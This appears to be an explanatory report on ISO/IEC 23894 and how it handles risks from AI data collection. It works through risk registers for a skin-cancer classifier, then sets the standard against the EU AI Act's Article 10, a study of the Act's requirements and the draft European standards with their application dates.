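| Event | The classifier misses a cancer on dark skin |
| Consequence | The patient receives treatment late or not at all; the company fails its safety and fairness objectives |
| Likelihood | 30% of cancers on dark skin, or 90 in every 1,000 cancers in use |
| Owner | Head of clinical data |
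| Control | Collect images at other clinics (A.7.3); require a difference of at most 5 points on new test data before release (a control of the company's own) |
| Residual risk | If sensitivity on dark skin rises to 85%, 115 missed cancers per 1,000, of which 45 on dark skin |

The last row is a forecast, and more images may not close the gap if the cancers are harder to see in the photographs. The company therefore has to test the new version before a manager accepts the residual risk. The company chose the 5-point limit itself. If it had chosen 25, the original classifier would have passed, and ISO/IEC 42001 would give an auditor little basis for objecting, unless a law or other external rule set a stricter limit.

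Now suppose that one clinic supplied photographs taken for treatment, and that the patients never agreed to their use in training a classifier. This needs a separate line in the register, because no measure of sensitivity would reveal it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The company obtained images whose patients never agreed to this use |
| Event | A patient objects, or a regulator orders the company to stop using the images |
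| Consequence | Patients lose control over their medical images; the company may have to delete data and retrain the classifier |
| Likelihood | Not yet known; the company must first establish how many images this affects and whether it has another legal ground for using them |
| Owner | Head of legal affairs |
| Control | Trace every image to its clinic (A.7.5); check the rights attached to it (A.7.3); ask the patients or remove the images |
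| Residual risk | Earlier versions of the classifier have already learned from the images; some patients cannot be reached |

In its statement of applicability, the company would include controls A.7.3 and A.7.5 and give these risks as the reason.

The two entries have different owners but concern the same images. If the clinic treated many of the dark-skinned patients, removing its photographs would make the first risk worse. Asking for permission could also make it worse if dark-skinned patients refuse more often, which would add non-response bias to the coverage bias. The company should therefore recalculate the sensitivity for each group after it settles consent.

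## How do practitioners use it, and is it enough for the EU AI Act?

There is little evidence about who uses ISO/IEC 23894 or what difference it makes. Nobody appears to have counted the organisations that follow it, and there is no register of them because nobody can issue certificates for it. No published case study seems to apply it to a real data set, and no study shows that following it reduces harm.

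ISO/IEC 23894 can help a company find problems in how it collected its data, but following the standard does not establish that the company complies with the EU AI Act.

### Evidence of use

The closest account from practice concerns ISO/IEC 42001. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, Adams describes what early adopters told the British Standards Institution (BSI). They named six kinds of risk they wanted to control, two of which relate to data collection. One was that the wrong training data could amplify bias and lead to discrimination. The other was uncertainty about who owns which data and how a company can legitimately process them. These match the points on unrepresentative data and sourcing in clause B.5 of ISO/IEC 23894, but the adopters did not name data poisoning.

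The account shows that companies worry about these faults, but it does not show that ISO/IEC 23894 helped anyone find them. Adams recommends ISO/IEC TR 24027 for bias and ISO 31000 for assessing risk, and does not mention ISO/IEC 23894. The account gives no number of organisations, and BSI sells the standards that the account describes.

Many of the adopters planned to introduce controls later, few had set up new monitoring, and some monitored their AI systems only ad hoc. Organisations that already followed BSI's standards on information security or quality management suggested updating their existing controls, which would cost less than creating new ones. Updating them is sensible for data poisoning, but a control that protects stored data will not show who is missing from the data.

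NIST's crosswalk, a table that matches ISO/IEC 23894 to the US institute's own AI risk framework, helps organisations use both. The framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST puts identifying risk sources (clause 6.4.2.3) under Map, where an organisation establishes the context and identifies the related risks. It puts identifying controls under Measure and treating risks under Manage. A company that already works through Map can therefore add Annex B to that step and ask how it collected its data, without starting a second process.

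The crosswalk matches headings, so it is not evidence that anyone has done the work or that the two documents are equally detailed. NIST matches the clause on setting up communication and consultation to Govern, but finds no counterpart for clause 6.2, on carrying them out. A team that works only from the crosswalk could overlook consultation, which can reveal who is missing from the data.

Testing whether the standard helps would not be very difficult. Researchers could give several teams the same data set with known collection faults, let half of them use Annex B, and count the faults each half finds. This test would measure detection but not harm, since a team can find a fault and not fix it.

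### The Joint Research Centre's objection

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

A provider can show that its system meets a requirement by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The system is then presumed to conform. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to any public authority that doubts the system's conformity.

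CEN-CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as EN ISO/IEC 23894, which makes it a European standard but not a harmonised one. A customer who sees "EN" on the cover could easily assume that it is harmonised.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, explains why existing international standards would not be enough for the Act. It makes two objections that apply to ISO/IEC 23894. First, international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. Second, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because they set no requirements for a system to meet.

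Nobody seriously disputes that ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, and this is enough to settle the legal question. The difference in objectives is a more fundamental problem, because it would remain even if SC 42 replaced every "should" in the text with "shall". ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does have requirements, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead. The views in the JRC brief are its authors' and not necessarily the Commission's, but the two agree on ISO/IEC 42001.

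On data, the JRC expects providers to take measures that fit the specific risks to people, and to produce evidence that their quality metrics are suitable. Clause B.5 includes neither expectation. But the JRC also warns in its brief that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive".

### Does considering human rights answer the objection?

A defender of ISO/IEC 23894 could reply that it does take people outside the organisation into account. Annex A lists safety, privacy and fairness among the objectives to consider, and clause 5.4.1 recommends taking account of stakeholders' expectations of privacy and fundamental rights. A company can also make compliance with the AI Act one of its objectives, which makes anything that might breach the Act a risk as ISO 31000 defines it.

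A conscientious company can do what the reply describes, but the company still decides how much weight to give these effects. In an invented example, a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It trained the software on records from employers with few older staff, and the software wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants over 55 each year. Better data would cost €500,000, while the company expects complaints and lost sales to cost €300,000 over the product's five-year life.

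If the company judges the risk by its own costs, it can consider the applicants' rights, record that it did, and retain the risk by informed decision. Because of the fault, 1,500 people will still lose a fair chance at a job. Another company might limit the difference in error rates between age groups and buy the better data. Both could truthfully say they had followed ISO/IEC 23894.

The reply therefore answers only part of the objection about objectives. A company can consider harm to outsiders in the process, but nothing in the guidance prevents it from trading that harm against its own costs. The reply also does not address the objection about guidance, because an authority cannot check a system against a recommendation to consider something.

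### What Article 10 asks about data collection

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Under paragraph 2, a provider's data governance has to cover how the provider collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection.

The question about the data's original purpose is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 23894. In the earlier skin cancer example, a clinic had taken some of the photographs to treat its patients. A team using B.5 might discover this while considering "ethical and legal risks", or it might check only the licence. If the classifier is high-risk, Article 10 requires the company to address the original purpose directly. Knowing that purpose does not make a new use lawful, and Article 10 does not itself require consent. Data protection law governs consent.

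Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system is intended to be used. Paragraph 4 adds the setting, including its geography and how people behave there. For a camera that detects people near a machine, the night shift is part of that setting. The Act does not give a figure for "sufficiently", so the provider faces much the same problem as under B.5, except that an authority can disagree with the provider's answer.

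| AI Act | What the provider has to address | Closest text in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(b) | Collection processes and the origin of the data | B.5 on collection and sourcing; clause 5.4.1 on rights to third-party data |
| Article 10(2)(b) | Original purpose of collecting personal data | Only the general reference to ethical and legal risks in B.5 |
| Article 10(2)(c) | Preparation, including labelling and cleaning | No specific entry |
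| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Examining the data for bias, and measures against it | B.5 on data quality and fairness |
| Article 10(3) | Representativeness | B.5 on data that become unrepresentative |
| Article 15(5) | Data poisoning | B.5 on unsecured collection |

Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. The Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this basis to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. An employer could use sensitive data about its own applicants to test recruitment software for bias, instead of relying on the vendor's results, but only where using that data is strictly necessary.

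### How much of the Act concerns risk sources?

The Act has no list of risk sources like Annex B. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, derives one by splitting Articles 8 to 15 into individual requirements. The researchers used the structure of the text and verbs such as "shall" to find 111 candidates. They kept 87 after removing 24 that imposed no obligation of their own, only gave permission, or were addressed to bodies such as the Commission.

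Four raters sorted the 87 requirements into three classes:

| Class | All articles | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses an AI-specific risk source | 27 | 11 |
| Requires a process | 40 | 7 |
| Requires documentation | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 19 |

Article 10 accounts for 22% of all the requirements but 41% of those that address AI-specific risk sources. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, concern process. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act deliberately leaves providers to identify most specific risks themselves. Providers therefore still need some way to think of risks that the Act does not name, and Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 can help. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues note that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, in which data change after training. B.5 covers this briefly in its point about data becoming unrepresentative.

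The raters also wrote 107 short labels for the risk sources they saw. Two researchers merged these into 40 distinct risk sources and kept only what they could trace to the legal text. The first two entries are an inappropriate data collection process and an inappropriate data source, both from Article 10(2)(b). That provision also covers the original purpose of collecting personal data, but the list has no separate entry for it. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering and research, and a data protection lawyer would probably have added one.

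Agreement between the raters was moderate to good, as measured by kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.61 for the class on AI-specific risk sources, the lowest value conventionally called substantial agreement. It was 0.66 for process and 0.73 for documentation. For one pair of raters, it fell to 0.46 on AI-specific risk sources, so the figure of 27 would probably change somewhat with other raters. The raters had already discussed 21 of the 87 requirements while refining their instructions, which may have raised the scores.

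When raters disagreed, each vote counted as 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00, depending on the rater's confidence, and the class with the highest total won. One confident rater could therefore outvote three unsure raters who agreed with each other, by 1.00 to 0.99.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that all four raters worked at the same institution, and that agreement among them shows the ratings were consistent but not that they were correct. They analysed the Act as originally published, before the Digital Omnibus, and describe their list as a minimum. They left a comparison with existing risk lists to later work, so the study does not measure how much of the Act ISO/IEC 23894 covers. The counts are also a poor guide to effort, because printing the provider's contact details in the instructions and using representative data each count as one requirement.

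### The European standards

CEN-CENELEC is writing separate standards for the Act. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first to appear, EN 18286 on quality management systems, on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for data management, including data collection. Any presumption that those procedures are adequate does not extend to the data sets themselves, which Article 10 covers.

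CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, is the draft closest in subject to ISO/IEC 23894. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC sent it out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. It uses "risk" in the product safety sense and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its scope states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

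The first entry in the skin cancer classifier's risk register listed consequences for both the patient and the company, but under prEN 18228 only those for the patient would count. The company could keep the others in a separate register, but could not use them to decide whether the risk to patients is acceptable.

The draft does not say how much risk is acceptable either. Providers have to establish objective criteria, but they choose the numbers themselves. A provider could still choose a generous limit, as the developer of the skin cancer classifier could under ISO/IEC 42001, but would have to express it in terms of harm to people. The draft also has an annex on ISO 31000, which should help companies that already use ISO/IEC 23894 and now have to think in terms of hazards.

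The other relevant draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, includes data collection and metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. B.5 has no such metrics, so this draft could fill its largest practical gap.

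James Davenport's June 2025 outline, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, lists chapters on dataset governance, raw data, annotations and maintenance, with separate passages on poisoned data and poisoned annotations. Another chapter, on using data sets, covers the independence of test data. This could address the problem of a test set that repeats the gaps in the training data, depending on how strictly the final text defines independence. Davenport, who led the working group, also asked for help with the legal phrase "strictly necessary", which is hard to turn into a technical requirement.

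### When the rules start to apply

The delay in writing these standards helped change the law. The Commission wanted them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN-CENELEC missed both dates. The Digital Omnibus eases the burden on companies and cites the late standards as one reason. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

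European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, has the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The same timeline lists prEN 18228, prEN 18284 and every other requested standard except EN 18286 as still under development in October. Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, so a provider that wants to prepare has to work from the Act itself and from drafts that may change.

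The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, so providers cannot rely on a standard as soon as CEN-CENELEC publishes it. About eleven weeks passed between CEN-CENELEC's announcement of EN 18286 and the date it became applicable. At that pace, CEN-CENELEC would have to publish the other two standards by mid-September 2027 for providers of recruitment software to rely on them from the first day.
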